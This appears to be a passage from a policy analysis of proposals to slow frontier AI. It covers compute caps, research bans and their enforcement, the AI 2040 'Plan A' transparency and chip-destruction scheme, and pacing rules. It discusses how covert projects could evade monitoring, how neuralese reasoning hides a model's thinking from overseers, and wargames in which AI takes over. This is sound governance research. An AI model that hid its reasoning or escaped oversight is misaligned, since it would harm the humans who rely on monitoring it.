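
| Limit on a research project | Innovations within the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 10^20 FLOP in total | 14 of 36 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |
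| 100 H100s | 20 of 23 |

The compute limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would hardly have affected this research. None of the 36 projects reached the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, even when all of a project's runs are added together, and two-thirds stayed below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which runs need no approval. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

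The study probably understates the compute that went into these innovations. It leaves out unpublished failed experiments, post-training, the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the later testing of methods in larger models. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner, or used slower hardware for longer.

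Compute caps might have more effect on this research in the future. Excluding projects that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Part of this growth may have happened only because researchers use more chips when they have more, so a cap would probably slow them less than these figures suggest.

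### What a research ban would cover

Article VIII of the draft treaty therefore restricts the research directly. Besides the chip research mentioned earlier, it covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. Countries could still develop AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and other specific uses, as long as the work didn't advance general abilities.

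A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which would have to stop. Countries would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited work. This broad wording is meant to stop a company from dividing a banned project among several countries.

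Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they support it because better algorithms would undermine the limits on chips, and a completely different approach to AI might need very little computing power from the start. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A ban can slow the discovery of new methods, but people would still know the existing ones.

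Governments would have several ways to enforce the restrictions:

- **Review before experiments.** Organisations would register their research plans, much as drug companies register clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, and would make it harder for deliberate violators to claim ignorance.
- **Review before publication.** Officials would check results before researchers could share them. Computer scientists often work in public code repositories, so they would have to change how they work.
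- **Monitoring of researchers.** Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and scan their code. Auditors could work full-time inside the most important organisations, as government inspectors have done at US nuclear power plants since 1978.
- **Secrecy within the field.** Companies would protect the methods they already have. This would delay outsiders but probably not stop them, because many valuable methods are small ideas that people can easily remember.
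- **Models that refuse.** Developers would train AI models to decline prohibited research, and data centres would run only approved models.

Barnett and colleagues (2025) saw no technological obstacle to tracking important researchers or to writing a ban into the rules that AI models follow. They expected that defining the forbidden research and monitoring researchers' computers would take significant effort. But making a model obey a rule is much harder than writing one. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that current methods for making models refuse requests or for removing their skills aren't robust. Users may also disguise a forbidden task as a permitted one.

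The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list and university researchers produced the other seven, so monitoring companies would cover most work of that kind. The list involves seven countries.

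### How much a ban could reduce the gap

Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level if governments made it illegal, because most researchers and companies would obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban.

Nobody knows how much progress would slow if effort fell that far. The next table shows the overhang in the three-year example if progress continued at different fractions of its usual rate, with progress measured on a logarithmic scale.

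| Share of progress that continues | Efficiency gain per year | Overhang with chips frozen | Overhang if chips double yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3-fold | 27 | 216 |
| 50% | 1.7-fold | 5.2 | 42 |
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 1.4 | 11 |
| None | None | 1 | 8 |

With chips frozen, halving the rate of algorithmic progress would shorten the possible catch-up from about 15 months to about seven. The benefit depends heavily on how fast algorithms would otherwise improve. If they would normally improve 10-fold a year, halving that rate would still leave a 32-fold gap after three years, even with chips frozen.

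Slower research would also make small clusters easier to regulate. If algorithms improved half as fast, the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 after about five years instead of two and a half.

However, a research ban could create its own backlog of ideas that researchers weren't allowed to test. When the ban ended, they could test many of them at once, with AI models helping to write the code. The gap would therefore be somewhat larger than shown in the table, which includes only methods that researchers already know work.

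### Secret research

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Eight H100s are enough for much of this research, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A ban would therefore have to rely partly on people reporting violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid financial whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, by giving them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, but no payments, because a country might see these as bribes to betray it.

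The treaty also allows up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection, so the United States or China could block any at its own sites. The two countries' intelligence agencies would still search independently, but they couldn't enter a secret laboratory without permission.

A covert project would have more trouble using its discoveries in a large model. Inspectors would already see the code of approved training runs and could look for unfamiliar methods, so the project could not use monitored data centres. It would need a large hidden cluster of its own, and large clusters are easier to find. This check works best against scale-dependent algorithms, which researchers have to test in large runs.

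Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. AI researchers earn much more, but they are few enough that a similar programme might be affordable.

These measures would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research. A secret project now has to recruit rare experts, whose disappearance from public life other governments might notice. A project that could run capable AI researchers on its own chips would need far fewer people, so fewer could report it. Barnett's 2026 paper therefore recommends restricting AI development before such systems exist. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes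 effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what AI models are working on as well as what people are doing.

### Which research is dangerous?

Regulators would have to recognise a dangerous line of research before anyone knew what it would be used for. Judging by Barnett's list, they would probably often fail. Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into smaller pieces, came from university researchers working on machine translation in 2015. Google's researchers also tested the first transformer mainly on translation. Another method on the list began in 2014 as a way to write faster code for graphics chips. The draft treaty would probably have classed the translation projects as research on specific applications and allowed them.

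A restriction would also be hard to apply to safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. A strict ban might have stopped its development, but a lenient one would let companies describe almost any improvement as safety work.

Scher's study leaves open which research governments should prohibit, but warns that well-meaning officials could damage legitimate research by applying restrictions badly, and that others could use the same powers for political repression. Reviews would also slow safety researchers, who need to share results and criticise each other's work. A narrow ban on publishing more efficient training methods would do less harm than requiring a licence for all AI research, but it would miss discoveries like those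 made in machine translation.

### Publishing everything instead

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes the opposite approach. Its Plan A would make nearly all AI research public and have the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but wants to delay it until 2040.

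The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let companies keep their research data centres but require them to record their code, experiments and training runs in a database inside the facility. Anyone could request information from the database, and whatever left the facility would become public. Anyone could also buy computing time there to run experiments on the newest models.

The models' weights would stay secret. To slow any theft, connections out of the facility would carry only about one megabyte a second. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days, even if the thief used the whole connection.

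Plan A predicts that openness would reduce the incentive to look for better algorithms. AI companies compete partly through private methods, and a company would gain much less from a discovery if it had to share it immediately. Plan A gives the example of models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps people notice dangerous behaviour, but each company worries that a rival will abandon it first. Under Plan A, everyone would see if a rival tried to, and the governments could ban the method before it spread.

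The main argument against secrecy is that it doesn't work very well. One rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under full transparency. The figure would still be 47% if researchers worked in secure buildings and published only edited reports, because they could remember methods when they went home. Researchers would have to stay on site with no outside contact to reduce it to about 14%.

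The authors say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates. The figures also don't cover how quickly methods would leak. A method that became public immediately would help a covert project much more than one that leaked after three years, and a long delay might be enough for a temporary pause.

Critics of the plan object that published methods could make it easier to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. People could also use the methods to improve models they had already downloaded, which no government could recall. Some doubt that openness would discourage research as much as the authors hope, because a company could still profit from using a discovery first. University researchers already publish most of their work and keep making discoveries. Publication also can't be undone if the plan proves mistaken.

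Plan A accepts that openness would help covert projects, but argues that bad regulation is the greater danger. Without openness, officials would depend on the companies they regulate for technical advice. To limit what leaks, Plan A proposes keeping researchers from developing dangerous methods. The United States and China would restrict how fast companies improve their algorithms, and would decide together which methods to allow. Plan A therefore also needs research restrictions and has the same difficulty deciding which research is dangerous, but many more people could examine the evidence and point out a mistake.

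Openness could increase or reduce overhang. If everyone knows about a powerful method that the rules forbid, A rises while permitted capability stays the same, and many developers could use the method as soon as the agreement ended. Openness would still reduce overhang if it discouraged enough research, but nobody has tested whether it would.

The benefit to safety research is clearer. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify each question it asked companies by linking it to a particular risk. The companies could then redact their answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of the information. Under Plan A, researchers could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

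The METR researcher also expects strong opposition, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. According to the transparency plan, companies might also avoid research that could make their models look bad, since they couldn't hide the results. A compromise would give independent auditors full access without making everything public. That would protect more secrets, but fewer people could check whether the auditors had missed something.

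### What earlier restrictions achieved

US law on nuclear secrets is the strongest precedent for restricting knowledge. The first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, kept the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts. The law created a category called Restricted Data. Since a second act in 1954, the category has covered information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. This information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently.

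In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government went to court, and the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) temporarily barred publication on 9 March and extended the ban later that month. US courts have very rarely stopped the press from publishing, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Other newspapers then printed the secret information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November. The courts never settled whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

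A ban on publishing AI research would probably be harder to defend in an American court than a ban on publishing technical details of a nuclear bomb. Judge Warren weighed free speech against the danger of nuclear war and saw "no plausible reason" for the public to know those details, according to Middle Tennessee State University. A more efficient training method is much further from being a weapon, and outside experts may need technical details to judge whether a model is safe. Governments might find it easier to restrict large experiments, because that would limit how people use chips rather than what they write.

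Nuclear secrecy also reinforced a physical barrier, since the material for a bomb is difficult to produce. The need for advanced chips is a similar barrier for AI, but developers need fewer of them as algorithms improve. Secrecy therefore matters more for AI, and governments would be trying to impose it after much of the knowledge had already spread.

Research can be hard to restrict when people outside government already have the knowledge, as happened with cryptography. In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency warned a professional society that its members might violate arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at international conferences. Researchers presented their work anyway, and a detailed paper on RSA, an encryption method later used widely on the internet, appeared the following year.

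The government had more success in limiting what companies could do with such ideas. Scher and colleagues note that export rules classed cryptography as a military technology until 1996. The government also placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents over the decades, under a 1951 law that can bar inventors from publishing or using their inventions. The rules hindered commercial use for years after the central ideas became public. Restrictions on AI methods might similarly slow companies that want to use those methods openly, while doing little to stop a covert project whose researchers had read the papers.

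Biologists have shown that scientists can also restrict their own research. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, researchers at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary safety guidelines that allowed most of the work to resume. The guidelines still ruled out especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

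Scher and colleagues take Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits when they are unsure whether they can contain a new danger. But the biologists involved postponed only a few kinds of experiment for less than a year, and could then make most of them safer with better laboratory precautions. Under the draft treaty, AI researchers would give up central parts of their field, possibly for decades, while companies that have invested billions in the work wait to resume it.

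## Is it safer to freeze chips or to freeze algorithms?

Freezing both chips and algorithms would keep the overhang smallest, but governments would have to shut down an industry and a field of research for as long as the rules lasted. A less drastic design holds back only one, so that AI keeps improving slowly. The AI Futures Project would hold back algorithms and let chips grow. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans towards holding back chips instead.

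### Why Plan A lets chips grow

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, about a year before AI companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. Developers briefly stop enlarging their models, then start again in January 2030. From then on, a group of countries called the Consortium restricts new algorithms, and most improvement comes from larger training runs. By the mid-2030s the best models outperform top human experts. The Consortium holds them at that level for several years, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

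Extra chips would let developers choose safer designs that need more computation. Plan A calls this extra computation a safety tax. Developers could, for example, keep models that reason in readable text, even if models that reason in internal numbers, known as neuralese, needed less computation for the same work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, discusses a safer design that needs ten times as much computing in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. If the chip stock keeps growing, developers will have enough computing for that design within a year or two, but if the stock is frozen, choosing the design slows them tenfold.

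This works well in the early years of Plan A, when the chip stock grows about 5-fold a year and a tenfold rise takes 17 months. From 2034 the stock grows only about 1.6-fold a year, so a tenfold rise takes five years. If developers discovered a safety tax late, it would therefore slow them almost as much as it would under a chip freeze.

Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones. He argues that making a model bigger adds only slightly to the risk, while the methods developers use to control their models can fail on a new design.

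Another reason is that inspectors can count and guard chips, while algorithms leak. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of Kokotajlo's coauthors, estimates how much of the progress made under Plan A would reach covert projects. It uses the transparency plan's estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. Progress from larger training runs would leak only if someone stole the finished models, which the post puts at 10%. If each source supplied half of all progress, covert projects would get 38% of the total. If larger training runs supplied 80%, that share would fall to 21%.

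Governments can also undo a build-up of chips by destroying them, which they can't do with algorithms. Kokotajlo worries that if companies kept inventing new methods, AI would become steadily more capable and nobody could reverse the process, even if the models began to improve themselves.

### What a larger chip stock does if the agreement collapses

Davidson criticised this strategy in July 2026 in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry wood to study the fire. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, and most of the wood represents the growing stock of chips.

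Few of these chips would be idle, because developers could use them to train larger models and serve customers, though not for rapid automated research. If the agreement collapsed, the same chips could run huge numbers of automated researchers and their experiments. The H × A formula doesn't capture this danger, because it measures how far capability could rise and Davidson is mainly worried about how fast it could rise.

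His arithmetic starts with the growth rates in a Plan A supplement. The chip stock grows about 100-fold from 2030 to the start of 2033, then roughly another 100-fold by 2040. If s is the speed-up from a tenfold increase in computing and K is the total increase,

speed-up of an intelligence explosion = s^(log10 K)

Davidson takes s to be about 5. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion that began in 2033 would be 25 (5²) times as fast as one that began in 2030. One that began in 2040 would be about 600 (5⁴) times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

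The value of s comes from the AI Futures Project's own modelling. *How much slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute?* models a company whose computing power for research and development suddenly falls to a tenth of what it was. The post's median estimate is that an intelligence explosion would take 6 times as long, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, the figure would be about 5.

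In the model, the cut slows progress twice. The company runs fewer experiments, so it finds better algorithms more slowly, and it also trains models more slowly with the algorithms it has. Suppose research effort grows with computing power raised to the power a, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Then

slowdown from a tenfold cut = 10^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

The slowdown approaches 10 if ideas get harder to find very quickly (a large b), but is only 10^a, the fall in research effort, if they barely get harder. The post takes its estimate of how research depends on computing from a poll of AI researchers. Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from uncertainty about the current rate of algorithmic progress.

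The table applies Davidson's calculation to the whole interval. It also includes the square-root rule from Gan's scenario, in which ten times as much computing power makes research 3.2 times as fast.

| Speed-up per tenfold rise in computing | Speed-up in 2033 | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length of a one-year explosion in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 (Gan's rule) | 10 | 37 days | 100 | 3.7 days |
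| 3.5 (low end) | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 (median) | 36 | 10 days | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 (high end) | 64 | 6 days | 4,096 | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to believe. They come from applying an estimate for one tenfold change four times in a row, although the post that produced the estimate says the relationship between computing and research effort might not hold even over a tenfold range. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that some steps take a fixed time. More chips don't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. To fit a year of progress into a day, developers would have to get around nearly every such delay.

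The 2033 figures depend on much less extrapolation, and Plan A broadly accepts them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be about a month away in 2033. Even in the slowest 2033 case in the table, governments would have only about five weeks to notice the explosion, agree on what was happening and respond.

Banned algorithms that companies had already published would add to the danger, because anyone who broke the agreement could apply them all almost immediately.

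More developers would also be able to start an explosion, because Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up. Davidson fears that this would make the agreement unstable, because a government that thought a rival could secretly build superintelligence within a week would be tempted to do it first. China has far less computing power than the United States today but would gain on it under Plan A, so he also worries that China would be much better placed to win the race if the agreement collapsed. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship. Kokotajlo answers that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the scenario.

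### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson had raised the problem with the Plan A team while they were drafting the plan. The plan's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each country destroy the chips the other had added since the agreement. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal in which countries deter each other's attempts to seize AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

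Plan A recommends that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and that China build its own in Canada, so that each country could easily attack the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular codes from the rival country. Plan A recommends both methods because hackers might defeat the codes, and the data centres would still be vulnerable to attack if they did.

If the agreement collapsed, each country would stop sending codes and move to seize the other's data centres. The owners would destroy their chips before leaving so that the other country couldn't take them. Kokotajlo hopes this would be nearly bloodless. Chinese missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia, close to Washington, could start a world war.

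*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the sites must be close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to defend its own, or both might decide that destroying the chips was too much trouble.

Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in cold storage, protected from destruction and roughly proportional to the stock it had before the agreement. According to figures Davidson cites, the United States would hold 80% of this reserve, China 8% and other countries 12%. If all other chips were destroyed, the computing power available for an intelligence explosion would return to about its 2029 level. The reset would be incomplete because developers would still know every algorithm published since then.

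Canadians might object to hosting data centres that a foreign army was expected to seize. Kokotajlo says other countries could take Canada's place, and that a host might want the money, part-ownership of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. A reader pointed out that Mongolia's electricity grid is far too small to run the data centres, and the authors replied that companies would build new power stations alongside them.

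### Would the safeguard work?

Davidson first doubts whether countries would **detect a violation** in time. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a delay of several days could be too long. The violator could also copy its models and new algorithms elsewhere before its rival destroyed the data centres, which would give it a lead in the next race. A government with millions of expert-level AIs could use them to find weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AIs worldwide to refuse such work, but notes that people trying to strengthen the equipment also have to study its weaknesses.

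Kokotajlo's reply relies on Plan A's research transparency. Data centres would publish records of their research as it happened, and rival companies and governments would be watching, so a company couldn't just wait for the auditors to leave, as it could if they visited once a month. That would be a good defence against a company that broke the rules openly or carelessly, but a weaker one against a government that falsified the records, which is the case Davidson has in mind. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario noted that, by its transparency plan's own account, a violator could hide research inside permitted activity, and asked for an estimate of how much.

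Countries would also have to **destroy the chips quickly**, because the violator could secretly disable the codes beforehand and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore ban each country's forces from the area around its own sites. Plan A's choice of locations would also help, since the United States would struggle to defend a site in Mongolia against China.

The problem gets harder when more than two countries can start an intelligence explosion. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be near the United States and some near China. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's chips and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the agreement together. Kokotajlo accepts that countries would argue over who could destroy whose chips and that the talks might fail, but he offers no arrangement that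 would solve this.

Davidson is most worried about whether a country would choose to enforce the agreement. Nuclear deterrence works because a country considering an attack expects the other to strike back. Under Plan A, however, fear of retaliation would discourage the country meant to enforce the agreement. If the United States broke the rules, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race.

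Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, either. Chip factories could quickly replace them, and by the 2030s robots could quickly replace the factories. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, in zones that the rival can also destroy. Nvidia campaigned successfully against a ban on selling one chip to China, so companies would probably fight a plan that lets a rival destroy their factories and robots.

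China would have another reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. If only the cold-storage reserves survived, China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous but thinks it should be, because otherwise countries might threaten to destroy chips over a tariff. He expects a country to act if it believes a rival is about to take over the world or lose control of a superintelligence, and to use ordinary diplomacy for lesser threats. He concedes that if other countries were only moderately worried, the United States might call their bluff and go ahead. Even then, he thinks the world would be better off than it is now, because people would have had several more years to study the risks.

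That is a fair defence of slowing down, but it doesn't address the objection about chips. In the case Kokotajlo describes, the extra chips remain and the explosion is many times faster than it would have been without the agreement. For the agreement to make things safer, the extra years of research would have to reduce the danger by more than the extra speed increased it.

His team has acted out something similar. In about ten of its exercises, players began with the United States and China already interested in Plan A. These games went much better on average than games that began with a race. But in roughly two of the Plan A games, the players limited how much computing went into AI development without finding out what developers were doing with it. The players made little progress on safety, a new American administration removed the limits, and AI took over. Ten games are too few to estimate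 how likely this is, but an agreement could plausibly end this way.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, adds that nobody would have a clear signal to act on. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. A country might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as its own economy depending less on chips.

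Kokotajlo's team replied that they had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better proposal, and think even this loose arrangement is better than none. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

Lie detectors that work well on people might help. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, predicts that they would make the agreement more stable, since leaders who refused a test would need an excuse. In the scenario, they arrive in 2037. By then the chip stock would have grown about 2,500-fold since 2030, so the agreement would have to survive most of the build-up without them.

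### Letting algorithms improve instead

Davidson would instead ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have better algorithms but no more chips than at the start. Building more would take time, which governments could use to negotiate again. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, also suggests a version that mainly limits compute, which he thinks governments could enforce more easily.

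A chip freeze by itself would do little to slow AI. If superintelligence were a year away when the freeze began, existing chips might be enough to reach it in a year or two. Davidson's alternative therefore also needs limits on how fast companies improve their algorithms, which brings all the difficulties of restricting research.

Davidson concedes that progress through software is probably less safe while the agreement lasts. With a fixed number of chips, developers would be drawn to smaller models that reason in neuralese instead of large ones that reason in readable text. He answers that people will eventually have to learn to make such models safe, and that weaker AI that is easier to understand could help. If they never learned, the world would have to live indefinitely with powerful algorithms that anyone could use by breaking the rules.

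The other drawback is that better algorithms would reach covert projects. Davidson proposes improving security and favouring algorithms that depend on scale, which are of little use to a project with few chips. Companies could also design their software and chips together, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on ordinary hardware.

He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would let software advance first because that keeps more options open. Governments that froze chips first could allow more later if neuralese proved too dangerous, although building them would take a while. If they instead began with a chip boom and then found that they couldn't detect violations quickly, they would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories, which few would be willing to do.

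This argument leaves out a drawback of software-led progress. A government that regretted allowing a new algorithm couldn't withdraw it, while it could at least physically destroy a chip. Relying on software therefore keeps open the option of building more chips later but gives up the option of returning to weaker algorithms. This would matter less at a slower pace, because companies that introduced only a few new methods each year and tested each one first would make fewer irreversible mistakes.

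Plan A*, a variant proposed in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, would restrict the supply of chips so heavily that research slowed for lack of computing power. It would make no serious attempt to stop algorithmic progress by other means. Its proposer thinks this would in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

The delay would require a deep cut in the computing power available for research. If each tenfold cut makes progress 6 times slower, stretching one year of work over 15 years takes a 32-fold cut, and stretching it over 30 years takes a 79-fold cut. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research and development. Plan A* would leave researchers 1.3 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies could use the other chips to serve customers only if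 inspectors could reliably tell that work from research. Otherwise, governments would have to take most of the chips away.

Supporters of limits on chips doubt that officials could regulate algorithms well enough for Plan A to work. One commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a dataset for making its AI more pleasant to use. The AI also seems slightly smarter, but the usual tests don't show it. An American agency with 200 staff is busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

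Halving the pace would be far too little for Plan A. At Davidson's value of 5, research doubles in speed when computing grows 2.7-fold, which takes about seven months at Plan A's early growth rate. If companies could use the new chips for research, they would soon be advancing as fast as before. Plan A therefore depends on strict limits on research as well as on algorithms. It was written in the hope that companies would lose interest in new methods if they had to publish them, but Romeo Dean, one of its authors, has since said that the plan must rely mainly on regulation.

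### What the choice depends on

The two approaches are safer at different times. Growing chips probably make AI safer while the agreement lasts, and fixed chips make a collapse less dangerous. Let p be the chance that the agreement collapses. Let g be how much growing chips reduce the risk of catastrophe if it lasts, and c how much they increase the risk if it collapses. Growing chips are the better choice if

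(1 − p) × g > p × c

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a coauthor's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. With p at 50%, the benefit g must exceed the harm c. At a constant annual risk, p is only 19% after three years, and g needs to be only about a quarter of c. The case for growing chips therefore weakens as the agreement ages, and c also rises as chips accumulate. The 50% is a personal judgement, and some of the failures it includes would be milder than a return to an unrestricted race.

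The more computing speeds up research, the slower a covert project would be compared with lawful research, but the faster an explosion would be if the pause collapsed. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while lawful research has around 100 million at the start. If each tenfold increase in computing makes research 8 times faster, the covert project would be about 120 times slower, and an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would be 64 times faster. If each tenfold increase makes research only 3.5 times faster, those figures fall to about 18 and 12. Leaked algorithms would help the covert project in both cases.

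Kokotajlo uses the first half of this argument to reassure people about covert projects. He says anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest developers to do it within months. But the more computing power matters, the more dangerous Plan A's own chip stock becomes, so someone who dismisses covert projects because they have too few chips should take Davidson's criticism especially seriously. Someone who thinks algorithms matter much more than chips has less reason to fear a large chip stock and more reason to fear software-led progress, because its discoveries would leak.

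Extra chips can also do less harm if AI would be very dangerous without an agreement anyway. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future without a slowdown at 20%. If the chance were about the same after an agreement with fixed chips collapsed, letting the chip stock grow could lower it by at most 20 percentage points, or 10 after allowing for the 50% chance that the agreement holds. For someone who puts the risk without an agreement at 10%, the same calculation gives up to 45 points. Pessimists about AI therefore have more reason to accept a growing chip stock, as long as it makes AI safer while the agreement lasts.

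Plan A could even create an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened. Davidson considers whether a shortage of computing power would prevent AI research from speeding itself up. One LessWrong reader doubts that current language models are close to an intelligence explosion, because they take too long to learn deep new skills. He thinks the main danger is that these models fund an enormous build-up of chips, which some later discovery could use. If he is right, Plan A would restrict algorithms, the less dangerous input, while multiplying computing power 10,000-fold.

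## Does slowing AI development store up less than stopping it?

Plan A depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement first. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked for preparations that could start sooner. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". About a week later, when more than 1,000 employees had signed the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. Their proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A.

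The overhang should grow more slowly under pacing than in a pause, because permitted capability rises. The size of the difference depends on what the rule restricts. For example, a company that has to move its chips to other work can move them back later, and one that has to wait before training a model can keep inventing better methods for it.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

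The simplest rule in the August proposal is a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap. As a next step, each company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. It could use the other 5% for capability research, which includes experiments, training runs and AI systems that help with either.

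Publication is meant to make the safety share easy to enforce. Without it, auditors would have to decide whether each experiment made AI safer or just more capable, and many experiments do both. As in Plan A, a company would gain little from capability research that it had to publish.

Too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their best models and methods out of it. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let auditors approve some redactions. They would start by reserving about 5% of compute for safety work, and raise that to perhaps 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability progress. Even then, they assume the published work would advance capabilities about as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research.

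The government would also test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if capabilities rose too fast or too slowly. Few chips would stand idle under these rules, but companies would build up computing power that they want to use for research and have to use for something else.

### Audited disclosures and a 15% cap

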